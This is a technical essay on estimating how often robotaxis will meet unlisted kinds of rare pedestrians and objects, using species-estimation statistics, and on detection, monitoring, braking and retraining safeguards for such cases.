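The test sets cover only kinds already on the list, so the analyst also has to estimate how often the car will meet something that isn't on it. Biologists have a similar problem when they trap butterflies and want to know how many species they haven't caught. Their statistical methods need only the number of times each kind has turned up.

### Kinds that turned up once

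The unseen probability is the chance that the next rare appearance met on the road belongs to a kind not yet recorded. Good-Turing estimation gives a simple approximation:

unseen probability ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of rare appearances recorded, and f₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Good published it in 1953. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) gives the history.

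Suppose a robotaxi company has recorded 2,000 rare appearances of pedestrians, and its analyst has sorted them into 180 kinds. Sixty of these kinds occur once and 30 occur twice. (All figures for this company are invented.) The unseen probability is about 60/2,000, or 3%.

This works because any of the 2,000 records could have arrived last. The last record would have been new to the analyst only if no other record belonged to the same kind, which is true of 60 records. The next record should therefore have about a 60 in 2,000 chance, or 3%, of being new. This reasoning doesn't depend on how common the various kinds are, and neither does the derivation in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013), which applies the method to microbes.

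The estimate has a standard error of about √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n, where f₂ is the number of kinds that occur twice. That is 0.54 percentage points here, so the 95% range runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%.

The same reasoning covers kinds with only one record. The 30 kinds that occur twice account for 60 records, and each of these would have been the second of its kind if it had arrived last. The next rare appearance therefore has another 3% chance of belonging to a kind recorded only once. In general, the chance of meeting a kind with exactly r records is about (r + 1) × fᵣ₊₁ / n, a formula that *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) attributes to Good. The company has at most one example of each kind behind 6% of its future encounters, which is far too few to test a detector.

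### How many kinds are missing

The number of missing kinds is much harder to estimate than the chance of meeting one. A common method is Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

total kinds ≥ kinds recorded + f₁² / (2f₂)

For the pedestrians, this gives 180 + 60²/(2 × 30) = 240 kinds, so at least 60 are probably missing.

The formula follows from the chances of meeting a kind zero, one or two times. If a kind turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, those chances are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. When all the rare kinds have the same λ, λ is 2f₂/f₁ and the number of missing kinds is f₁/λ, or f₁²/(2f₂). With the counts here, λ is 1. Some kinds are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing, so the true number is usually higher.

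The true number of kinds can be much higher than the Chao1 estimate. Suppose that another 10,000 kinds exist, each with a λ of only 0.0001. Together they would add about one record to the sample. Chao1 would rise from 240 to 243, although the true total would be over 10,000. The unseen probability would also hardly change, but this would be correct, because the car would almost never meet any of those kinds. An analyst should therefore rely on the unseen probability and treat the estimated number of kinds as a minimum.

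The analyst needs an encounter rate to convert the 3% into miles. If the cars meet one rare appearance of a pedestrian every 500 miles, they meet 2,000 per million miles, and 3% of those, or 60, would be of unlisted kinds. Some of the 60 would be repeats. If there are 60 missing kinds, all equally common, the cars would meet about 60 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 38 of them in the next million miles.

The Good-Toulmin formula forecasts new kinds without assuming that they are equally common. For further driving that is t times as long as the original, it predicts

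f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

new kinds. Another 100,000 miles makes t = 0.1, so the company should expect about 6 − 0.3 = 5.7. The classic example concerns a naturalist called Corbet, who had trapped 118 butterfly species once and 74 twice. From the full table in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), the formula predicts 75 new species in another two years of trapping. It becomes unstable when t is greater than 1, so a company shouldn't use it to forecast beyond a doubling of its mileage.

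### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2018 position paper that a team might never make its car safe by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. In his summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that the real world may contain so many rare surprises that fixing them one by one makes little difference.

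Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would show each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same test would show only 1% of them, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

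The table makes the same comparison with surprises 100 times as frequent and a test of 10 million miles.

| | 100 kinds, each once per million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up | 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds that turn up once | 0 | About 990 |
| Unseen probability after the test | About 0% | About 99% |
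| Surprises removed by fixing 100 kinds | All | 0.1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind found | No surprises left | About 10,100 |

A company that tracks only how often its cars get into trouble can't tell the two cases apart, because the number of surprises is the same in both. Good-Turing estimation can be used to distinguish them because it takes repeats into account. If a thousand surprises include hardly any repeats, fixing them one at a time is close to useless.

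### Which case driving resembles

Koopman put a question mark in his claim about the real world, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", but he has since become more pessimistic. His recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* says that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all, and that the industry's use of remote human assistants amounts to admitting defeat. His judgement is informed, but the essay doesn't count the kinds of edge case. Companies would also have reason to use remote assistants if the number of kinds were large but finite and they hadn't yet caught them all.

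Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, also expects a heavy tail but is more optimistic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026, *Driving The Long Tail*) write that rare scenarios together dominate the safety risk, but that the tail is "enumerable" with the right tools. Their tool, Meteor, uses a vision-language model to name a type of failure, find or generate more examples, and check that the failure recurs. They demonstrate Meteor, their company's own product, with a gallery of scenarios, but don't estimate how many remain to be found.

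One mathematical model assumes that the probability of the i-th most common scenario is proportional to i^(−1.25). It predicts that errors fall in proportion to the amount of training data to the power −0.1, which is roughly how slowly large networks improve in practice. This is weak evidence for that distribution, since networks could improve slowly for other reasons. A company could also check the model's prediction that the total probability of scenarios not yet seen falls in proportion to the number of records to the power of about −0.2. Ten times as much driving would then reduce this probability by only 37%, and a tenfold reduction would take 100,000 times as much driving.

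Evidence about driving behaviour supports the same conclusion. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one heavy-tailed formula fits human and automated driving in datasets from several continents, including rare safety-critical events. However, we can infer little about how many kinds of costume exist from how drivers brake and steer.

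Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi mishaps, such as those around school buses, involve relatively common situations, which a short list could deal with. Failures are probably a mixture of common and rare kinds, so fixing the common ones first would bring large improvements, and later fixes would bring much smaller ones. Each company can track its progress by plotting its own unseen probability against miles driven.

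### How the estimates can go wrong

The result depends on how finely the analyst divides the kinds. Suppose a reviewer merges "person carrying a door" with "person carrying a mattress" and makes many similar changes. Of the 60 kinds that occurred once, 24 join more common kinds, 16 merge in pairs into eight kinds with two records each, and 20 stay as they are. Of the 30 kinds that occurred twice, 18 join more common kinds.

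| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds recorded | 180 | 130 |
| Kinds with one record | 60 | 20 |
| Kinds with two records | 30 | 20 |
| Unseen probability | 3% | 1% |
| Chao1 estimate of all kinds | 240 | 140 |

Merging entries doesn't change what appears on the road. The 1% is the better estimate if a detector that has learned to recognise people carrying mattresses also recognises people carrying doors, which the merging rules are meant to ensure. If it doesn't, merging has hidden a real gap in the list.

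In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) observed the same effect with wearable motion sensors. They started with 14 activities, then split them by sensor tilt (44 states) and then also by movement intensity (78 states). The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose with each refinement. They point out that an estimate based on merged states is only a lower bound on the true share.

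The records also have to be independent. Suppose 20 of the 30 kinds with two records have the same person in both, because two of the company's cars passed that person on the same street. Counting each person once leaves 1,980 records, with 80 kinds that occur once and 10 that occur twice. The unseen probability rises only from 3% to 4%, but the Chao1 estimate rises from 240 kinds to 500. Chao1 is very sensitive to the number of kinds that occur twice, which is another reason not to rely on it.

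Large events cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives Halloween and Mardi Gras as examples of days when many cars in a fleet see novel-looking pedestrians at once. A hundred similar costumes at one parade can make a kind of appearance look common even though the fleet has met it on only one occasion. It may be sensible to count records per event as well as per person and see whether the estimate changes.

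A more serious problem is that the estimate counts only the rare appearances that someone notices. If the detector never boxes a kind of appearance, that kind may not enter the list even once, and the estimated probability of unseen kinds will then be too low, however long the cars drive. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends investigating near misses and odd but harmless behaviour, because surprises are easy to dismiss when nobody gets hurt.

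An independent audit can measure how much the team overlooks. Annotators could watch raw video from 25,000 randomly chosen miles without seeing the detector's output. At one rare appearance per 500 miles, they should find about 50. If the 3% estimate is right, only one or two of these should belong to unlisted kinds, and the chance of finding five or more is less than 2%. If they did find that many, the team would have good reason to think its usual search systematically misses some kinds.

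The estimates are also reliable only if next year's roads resemble last year's. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 records come from Halloween, and that 25 of these are each the only record of their kind. The chance that the next rare appearance is new would then be 25/50, or 50%, on Halloween but only 35/1,950, or 1.8%, on other days. The average of 3% would be far too low for Halloween and too high for the rest of the year. A new city may bring unfamiliar work clothes or carrying habits, and a new type of vehicle, such as a cargo bicycle with a roof, can turn up everywhere within a year. No statistic based on old records can predict these changes, so the team should calculate a separate estimate for each city and season and start again when it expands.

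A sudden event can also affect a whole fleet. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during a December power outage in San Francisco, although the company had claimed 100 million miles of driverless experience. An outage isn't a rare appearance, but it illustrates how little evidence many miles of driving can provide about conditions the cars didn't encounter.

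In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Another contributor agreed that assuming a constant world is normally wrong, but still thought such calculations useful, because a claim that fails even under the best conditions is clearly too optimistic. The 3% is useful in the same way, because if it is already too high, the company needn't argue about whether the world is stable.

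### Species estimation in driving research

Researchers have applied related methods to traffic scenarios, but nobody seems to have published a Good-Turing estimate for unusual-looking pedestrians or vehicles. Pal and colleagues come closest to a general method for machine learning, but their data come from wearable sensors and hospital admissions. They also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, so their experiments test the idea of counting poorly covered states more than they test the Good-Turing estimate.

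Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) worked with Audi on motorway traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used a network to sort scenarios into a chosen number of categories, based on the vehicles' positions and speeds. They treated completeness as a coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of coupons. They added an imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulated how many scenarios it would take for every category, including that one, to turn up. Dividing the traffic into more categories increased the data needed.

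The calculation is useful for planning. If the robotaxi company is missing 60 kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, it would need about 14,000 more records to have a 95% chance of seeing them all, which would take about seven million miles of driving. But the analyst has to choose the probability of the imaginary category, whereas the Good-Turing estimate is calculated from the records.

Other studies count the gaps in a list of possible scenarios. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) analysed 113,767 segments of simulated driving and found that 3,702 scenario classes never occurred. Like pairwise coverage, this count includes only features the researchers had already defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a list may describe everything in the driving data even though the data lack relevant parts of the operational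 design domain. Good-Turing estimation at least gives a measure of that gap.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448, last revised in 2022, is the international standard for hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken. A typical case is a detector that works as designed but doesn't recognise a person in a costume. The standard classifies scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in unknown scenarios to an acceptable level and support this with statistical testing.

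The standard doesn't specify what level is acceptable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario must be "sufficiently small", and that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give the necessary numbers. The company's 3% alone can't show whether the risk is acceptable, because it includes unlisted kinds that the detector would handle well.

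ISO 21448 also requires developers to consider whether a hazard and its circumstances occur together. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a full-body costume and 10% of pedestrians appear in the dark. If the two were independent, one pedestrian in a million would be a costumed person in the dark. But if 80% of costumed pedestrians appear in the dark, the rate is one in 125,000, eight times as high.

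*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) objects that the standard presumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before they deploy the car. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that, with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company can afford. The objection matters less for driver assistance, because a system that corrects nine out of ten of a driver's mistakes is already useful, as *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) points out. A robotaxi has no driver to handle the situations its system gets wrong.

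UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, puts more weight on what happens after release. It requires developers to present a safety case, which Koopman and Widen describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard includes long lists of prompts about exceptional conditions, and it expects developers to learn from unforeseen events in service and to monitor safety performance indicators, which compare claims in the safety case with what the fleet encounters. If a company claims that no more than 5% of the rare appearances its cars meet are unlisted, and the figure for March is 8%, it has to investigate and revise either the car or the claim.

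Only some failures count as surprises for this purpose. *Surprise Metrics* separates ordinary software bugs from gaps in what the developers knew they had to handle. If a car misses a costumed person because its camera software crashed, the engineers have a bug to fix, but the failure isn't evidence that the list is missing a kind of appearance.

### When to stop searching

The unseen probability isn't enough to decide when to stop, because a few kinds can account for most of the danger. Suppose that, before the team retrained the detector, an encounter with any of 59 of the 60 kinds with one record had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. For the remaining kind, a person lying on the road, the chance was 1 in 100. That kind accounts for 94% of the danger. Pal and colleagues allow for this by weighting each state by its risk, but here the total would depend almost entirely on whether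 the cars happened to encounter that one person. Setting separate limits for dangerous kinds and the rest is safer.

The limits need a benchmark, such as the death rate for US traffic, which Koopman, Kane and Black give as one per 85 million vehicle miles in 2016. The company might allow a tenth of that rate, or one death per 850 million miles, for ordinary unlisted kinds, and another tenth for dangerous ones.

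For ordinary kinds, the expected number of deaths is the encounter rate times the unseen probability times the chance of a death per encounter. With 2,000 encounters per million miles and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death per encounter, the unseen probability has to be below 5.9%. The upper end of the company's range is 4.1%, which meets this limit.

For dangerous kinds, let q be the chance that an encounter kills someone, a the acceptable number of deaths per mile, and M the number of miles since the cars last met a new dangerous kind. By the 3/n bound, the team can be 95% confident that such encounters occur no more than 3/M times per mile. It therefore needs

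M ≥ 3q / a

With q = 1/100 and a = 1/850 million, M is 25.5 million miles. The company has driven one million miles and came across a person lying on the road in that distance, so it can't stop searching. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need to go about a year without finding another dangerous kind.

A reasonable rule would let the team end its dedicated search when all of these conditions hold:

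- The upper limit of the unseen probability is low enough for ordinary kinds.
- The cars have driven at least 3q/a miles without meeting a new dangerous kind.
- Those miles cover every city in the operational design domain and a full year, including Halloween.
- An independent audit has found no sign that the search overlooks particular kinds.
- Monitoring continues in service, and the company has decided in advance which findings would restart the search or take cars off the road.

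The last condition is needed because the others describe only the past. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends detecting anomalies and near misses during operation and treats design as never finished. Miles driven before a software update may still count, since the update doesn't change how people dress or what they carry. But it can change q, so the team has to retest the detector after each update.

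If the tail is heavy, new dangerous kinds will keep turning up and the company may never complete the 25.5 million miles. Lengthening the list won't help much then, so the company would have to reduce q, the chance that an encounter with an unlisted kind kills someone. Reducing q from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would shorten the required distance to 2.55 million miles.

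## Protecting against cases that nobody listed

A company can't collect examples of a form that nobody has thought of, so the car has to behave safely even when it doesn't fully recognise the object. How much it needs to recognise depends on the object.

| Object | What safe driving requires | What is missing if the car only detects "something there" |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry on its side | The lane is blocked | Nothing |
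| Person in a costume | The object may move, and it is a person | Whether it will enter the road, and who should give way |
| Ramp closure sign | What the sign means and which lane it applies to | Nearly everything |

### Detecting occupied space

Class-agnostic obstacle detection finds occupied space without identifying what occupies it. The simplest method needs no training and groups the lidar points above the road surface into clusters, as was done to select scenes for CODA. Any large enough cluster in the lane counts as an obstacle, so the method can detect a lorry from its roof as well as from its rear doors. However, if the program removes all points within 30 cm of the surface to ignore bumps, it also removes most people lying down.

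A neural network can use fainter evidence. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) reports that merging all the classes of an ordinary 3D detector into one called "object" is ineffective on its own. A likely reason is that annotators drew boxes only around known classes, so training penalises the network for every box it draws around an unlabelled object, such as an armchair, and it learns to treat these objects as background.

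Occupancy prediction doesn't need boxes. The network divides the space around the car into small cells and outputs the probability p that each is filled. Lidar can supply the correct answers. A pulse that returns from 30 metres away shows that the cell at 30 metres is filled and the cells before it are empty. The cells behind it remain unknown, and training ignores them. With o = 1 for a filled cell and o = 0 for an empty one, the loss for a cell is

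−o ln p − (1 − o) ln(1 − p)

This formula contains no class names, but scarce examples can still cause errors. A grid of 80 by 80 metres, 6.4 metres high, has 640,000 cells if each is 40 cm wide, and a person lying on the road fills about ten of them. A network that works from camera images has to infer depth from what surfaces usually look like, and it can flatten an unfamiliar shape into the road while barely raising its total loss. Labels for moving objects can also be wrong. Developers fill in hidden surfaces by combining scans from several seconds, which smears moving objects unless a program realigns their points. That program usually relies on annotators' boxes, which an unlisted object may not have.

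Many occupancy networks also give each filled cell a class, so they can still mislabel objects that fit none of the listed classes. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair standing in the road that a lidar network labelled as road. The sensor had measured the chair, but a planner relying on the label would have driven into it. *LOC* (2025) argues that detecting unknown objects matters more in driving than detailed class names, and that training on many categories teaches networks how known classes relate to one another rather than how to find unknown ones.

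Li, Xiang and colleagues train a network to detect unfamiliar obstacles by adding invented ones to lidar scans. Their program picks a patch of road, generates a smooth random pattern over it, raises the points where the pattern is highest, and labels the largest connected lump as unfamiliar. They invented obstacles because the unlabelled objects already in the recordings are mostly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and the network might have learned to recognise only those. The method scored an average precision of 61.31% over the lidar points of STU, a dataset of real road hazards, which is more than ten times the previous best. This is strong evidence for training on invented shapes, although a lump of raised road resembles debris more closely than it resembles a person in a dinosaur costume.

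*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) estimates the probability that any chosen region is empty, which a planner could apply directly to the path ahead. The estimates are meant to be calibrated, so that 99.9% of the regions given a 99.9% probability of being empty are empty. But 1,000 of every million such regions would still be occupied, and those could include every region where a person is lying on the road.

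### What lidar and radar add

A camera network has to recognise something about an object before it can locate it. Lidar measures distance directly, so it returns points from an oddly shaped object whether or not any training set contained one.

The number of lidar points on an object depends on its size and distance. If the lidar sends out a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and vertically, an overturned lorry with a roof 7 metres long and 2.5 metres high gives about 140 points at 100 metres, where the roof covers 4.0 by 1.4 degrees. A person lying across the lane gives 10 to 20 points at 50 metres. At 100 metres they give about five, or none if they lie between two rows of pulses.

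Radar works better in fog and measures speed directly, but it measures only the part of the speed towards or away from the car. It therefore detects almost no speed from a person crossing at a right angle. Software that discards echoes from stationary objects will also ignore a stationary lorry.

Training one network on both camera and lidar data can lose the lidar's advantage. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real driving scenes, some with unfamiliar objects such as ladders, chairs and shopping carts. Adding cameras to one lidar network raised its average overlap with the correct regions by 13.46 percentage points in ordinary scenes, but lowered the overlap for known classes by 2.65 points in the scenes with unfamiliar objects, which also came from other places. It would be wise to keep a simple geometric check on the lidar points outside the combined network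 and let it trigger braking by itself.

### Expecting a costumed person to move

A program can follow filled cells from scan to scan and calculate their speed without naming the object. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) addresses this task, called class-agnostic motion prediction. This approach works well enough for a person in a bear suit who is already walking across the road. But if the same person is waiting at the kerb, their speed is zero, like a bush's. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, they can be a metre into the lane in less than a second. Past movement can't replace knowing that the object is a person, and even a correct class doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, as the towed pickup showed.

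An open-vocabulary detector might supply that knowledge, because it has learned from huge collections of images and text, which presumably contain many more costumes than any driving archive. It compares image regions with written descriptions, as a text search of an archive does, so the analyst can add "person in a costume" by typing it. An ordinary detector would need new labels and retraining. However, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), open-vocabulary detectors find an object's pixels in the image but not its position in the street, so another program has to work that out.

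*OV3D-Bench* (2026) tested seven open-vocabulary detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera, and found that they failed mainly at naming objects rather than locating them. That is tolerable for an overturned lorry, but it matters more for the costumed person, because a detector may draw an accurate box and label it a statue. Somebody also has to write the descriptions that the detectors use, so a form that nobody listed is covered only if a general phrase such as "person" or "large object" happens to match it. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) needs no descriptions and estimates whether a box holds any object, known or unknown, but it does not determine whether that object is a person.

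### Planning for an uncertain label

The planner shouldn't depend too heavily on an object's class label, because the label will sometimes be wrong. The tracker should store the object's positions and speed separately from its class, so that a change of label doesn't erase the motion history, as it did in Uber's software in Tempe. It should also keep a probability for each class. If an object is 50% likely to be a cyclist and 30% likely to be a pedestrian, with the other 20% unknown, the car needs at least three forecasts: moving along the lane, crossing it, and standing still. Acting only on the most likely forecast would ignore the 30% chance that the object is a pedestrian, who may be about to cross.

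The planner can then choose a speed that leaves room to stop under every forecast that is both plausible and dangerous. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a,

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a person in a costume steps out from the kerb 18 metres ahead. The car starts braking half a second later and slows down at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Outcome |
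|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | Hits the person at 28 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 10.3 m | Stops 2 metres short |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | Stops 8 metres short |

Slowing by 10 km/h in advance is therefore enough to prevent this collision. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car takes 17 metres to slow from 50 to 40 km/h. With the half-second delay, it has to begin responding 42 metres from the person. It doesn't need to have identified the person by then, because an upright object beside the road with an unstable label is reason enough to slow down this much.

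On a motorway at 110 km/h, the stopping distance is 93 metres. The lorry's 140 points at 100 metres allow the car to detect it just in time to stop. The person's five points may not be enough for detection, and the planner can compensate only by driving more slowly.

A remote operator who sees the camera image will usually recognise a person in a costume at once. But at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second, so the operator can't help until it has slowed down or stopped. The operator can then help decide how to continue, such as whether to drive around a lorry.

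### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

*Detecting What Matters* (2025) notes that a detector may miss an unfamiliar object or give it a wrong label with high confidence. Neither error produces a warning. A monitor is a second program meant to warn of such errors. It may look for inputs unlike the training data or for signs that the detector is failing.

Yan and colleagues tested monitors that look for unfamiliar lidar points. The best monitor wrongly flagged 32.66% of the known points when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Unknown points are rare, so the false alarms far outnumbered them. With a threshold chosen on separate scenes, correctly flagged points made up only 1.07% of all points that the monitor flagged or should have flagged. Raising an alarm only for compact clusters of flagged points would remove some false alarms. The unknown objects all belonged to novel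 classes, so the test doesn't show whether a monitor would flag a known class with a rare appearance, such as a person in a costume.

Flagging unfamiliar cells in an occupancy grid seems no easier. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 65.50%, roughly the chance that an unfamiliar cell is ranked as more unfamiliar than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. The car could still avoid an unfamiliar cell if the network marks it as filled but doesn't flag it as unfamiliar.

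In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) present a monitor that summarises a lidar detector's internal activity over four frames and estimates whether the detector has missed an object in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, 918 of which contained a miss.

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Other frames that raise a false alarm |
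|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

In the middle row, the monitor would raise about 830 correct alarms and 3,300 false ones, which is too many for a car to brake at each one. The alarms also don't show where the missed object is. Most of the misses probably involve distant or hidden objects, so the monitor could do better or worse on rare appearances.

The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing as a warning signal. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to detect at least one of them with high confidence.

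A detector trained in summer may still find everyone in a snowy street, so an unfamiliar input doesn't always cause a failure. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor on images in which a detector had missed somebody. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision network, and rejects the image if the two don't match. On everyday photographs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. On cartoons, it found only 19.3% of the people in accepted images, so the monitor apparently accepted many images in which the detector had missed most of the people. The people in cartoons looked the least like those in ordinary photographs, though cartoons don't directly test how the monitor handles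 real people in costumes.

A car can't refuse to deal with the street in front of it, so an alarm has to lead to some action. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest either a manoeuvre that minimises risk or a question to a human operator. Whether a company can afford this depends on the number of false alarms. At the invented rates used earlier, the fleet of 500 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year meets about four pedestrians of an unlisted kind per day. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every ten miles and an operator spends two minutes on each, the company needs about 230 hours of operators' work per day, nearly all of it spent on false alarms.

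These monitors are currently better suited to choosing recordings for annotators, where a false alarm wastes half a minute of an annotator's time. In the car, an alarm could justify slowing down slightly but not braking hard.

### Signs that the car can't read

Detecting occupied space does little to help a car obey a ramp closure sign. The lidar registers the sign as a plate on a post beside an empty ramp, so nothing prevents the car from driving up the ramp.

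Lidar can still show that a sign is there when the camera detector can't identify it. Most official signs have a coating that reflects light straight back to its source, so they return unusually strong lidar echoes. The car can treat such a sign as an unknown instruction. It could slow down, send the image to an operator, or choose a route that avoids the ramp. This won't work for a hand-painted board, which has no such coating, or for a sign that the detector misclassifies with high confidence.

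The safer remedy is to get the same information from another source, such as a map of planned closures. After an operator reads a sign for one car, they can add the closure to that map for the rest of the fleet. Cones across the ramp also block the car as obstacles, provided that the planner doesn't route it through a gap between them.

### What unnecessary braking costs

All these protections make the car more cautious, and caution can also injure people. Sudden braking and swerving injured test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, at least 24 times in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Whiplash and sprains were typical. The injuries appeared in reports that employers had filed with OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which TechCrunch examined in 2026.

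BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* gives more of TechCrunch's findings. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. In Phoenix, a car braked for no known reason and its test driver was off work for over 150 days. The braking had no clear cause in at least two further cases, so the car may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Zoox drivers described abrupt stops for debris that didn't exist.

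Some of the braking was probably justified. SlashGear mentions a Waymo test driver who needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Other stops happened because the whole Zoox system shut down, rather than because of false detections. Zoox replied that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. The reports cover only employees, so they give no injury rate for passengers.

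People outside the car are at risk too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In many of them, other drivers made serious mistakes. When the Waymo car made a mistake, it was almost always by being too cautious, such as stopping on a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

How hard a robotaxi brakes affects whether the car behind hits it. Suppose another driver follows at 50 km/h with a gap of 14 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver hits it, because avoiding a collision would take a gap of 21 metres. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of 7 metres is enough, but the robotaxi needs 39 metres to stop instead of 23, including its half-second delay. It should therefore brake early and gently when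 the evidence of danger is uncertain, and brake hard only when the danger is clear or there is no room left to wait.

Stopped cars also block roads. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. The same could happen without a malfunction on the morning of a carnival, if every car in a fleet stops and waits for an operator when it meets an unfamiliar object.

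### Retraining on newly found examples

Once a car encounters an appearance that isn't on the list, such as the marathon runner in a foil blanket, the team can add it and retrain the detector on new examples. Published gains from mined training data suggest this can work well. But retraining changes the whole network, so the new version may miss people the old one detected.

To check for this, the team can run both versions on the same objects and count those that only one version finds, as with the paired images of costumed and ordinary pedestrians. Suppose the new version misses 60 of 10,000 ordinary pedestrians whom the old one found, and finds 50 whom the old one missed. Recall has fallen by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error is √(60 + 50)/10,000, which is also about 0.1 points, so there may be no real loss.

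Even so, the team can't ignore a possible loss of 0.1 points. If the cars meet 100,000 ordinary pedestrians for every runner in foil, such a loss would add 100 missed pedestrians for each runner the new version finds. To measure such losses more precisely, the team can run both versions on a million unlabelled pedestrian tracks and have annotators check only the tracks where the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of the tracks, annotators would have 5,000 to check, which would take about 42 hours at half a minute each. The standard error would fall to 0.007 points.

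That still corresponds to seven pedestrians per runner, so the team can't decide from statistics alone whether to release the new version. The annotators should also record what the newly missed people have in common. If most are children, or people close to the car's path, the team should reject the version even if the total has barely changed. The team should run the same comparison for false alarms and for every other kind on the list, then replay the recordings through the complete driving software, because a detector that finds more people can still make the car brake unnecessarily more often.

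### Restricting where the car drives

Retraining takes time. Until the team has shown that the new version works, the company can narrow the operational design domain. For foil blankets, it only has to keep its cars away from the marathon route one day a year. Waymo accepted a much larger restriction when it stopped driving on motorways before the recall over closed lanes.

A restriction has to depend on something that the car or its dispatcher can determine beforehand. A ban on streets with people lying on them is useless, because the car fails to detect those people. The company could instead limit its cars to 30 km/h at night around bars and festival grounds, where people are more likely to be lying on the street. Some hazards can appear anywhere. Zoox recalled its cars in July 2026 after one ran into difficulty in heavy smoke from a fire. For forms that nobody has listed, the company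 can't know which streets to avoid, so lower speeds are the most useful restriction.

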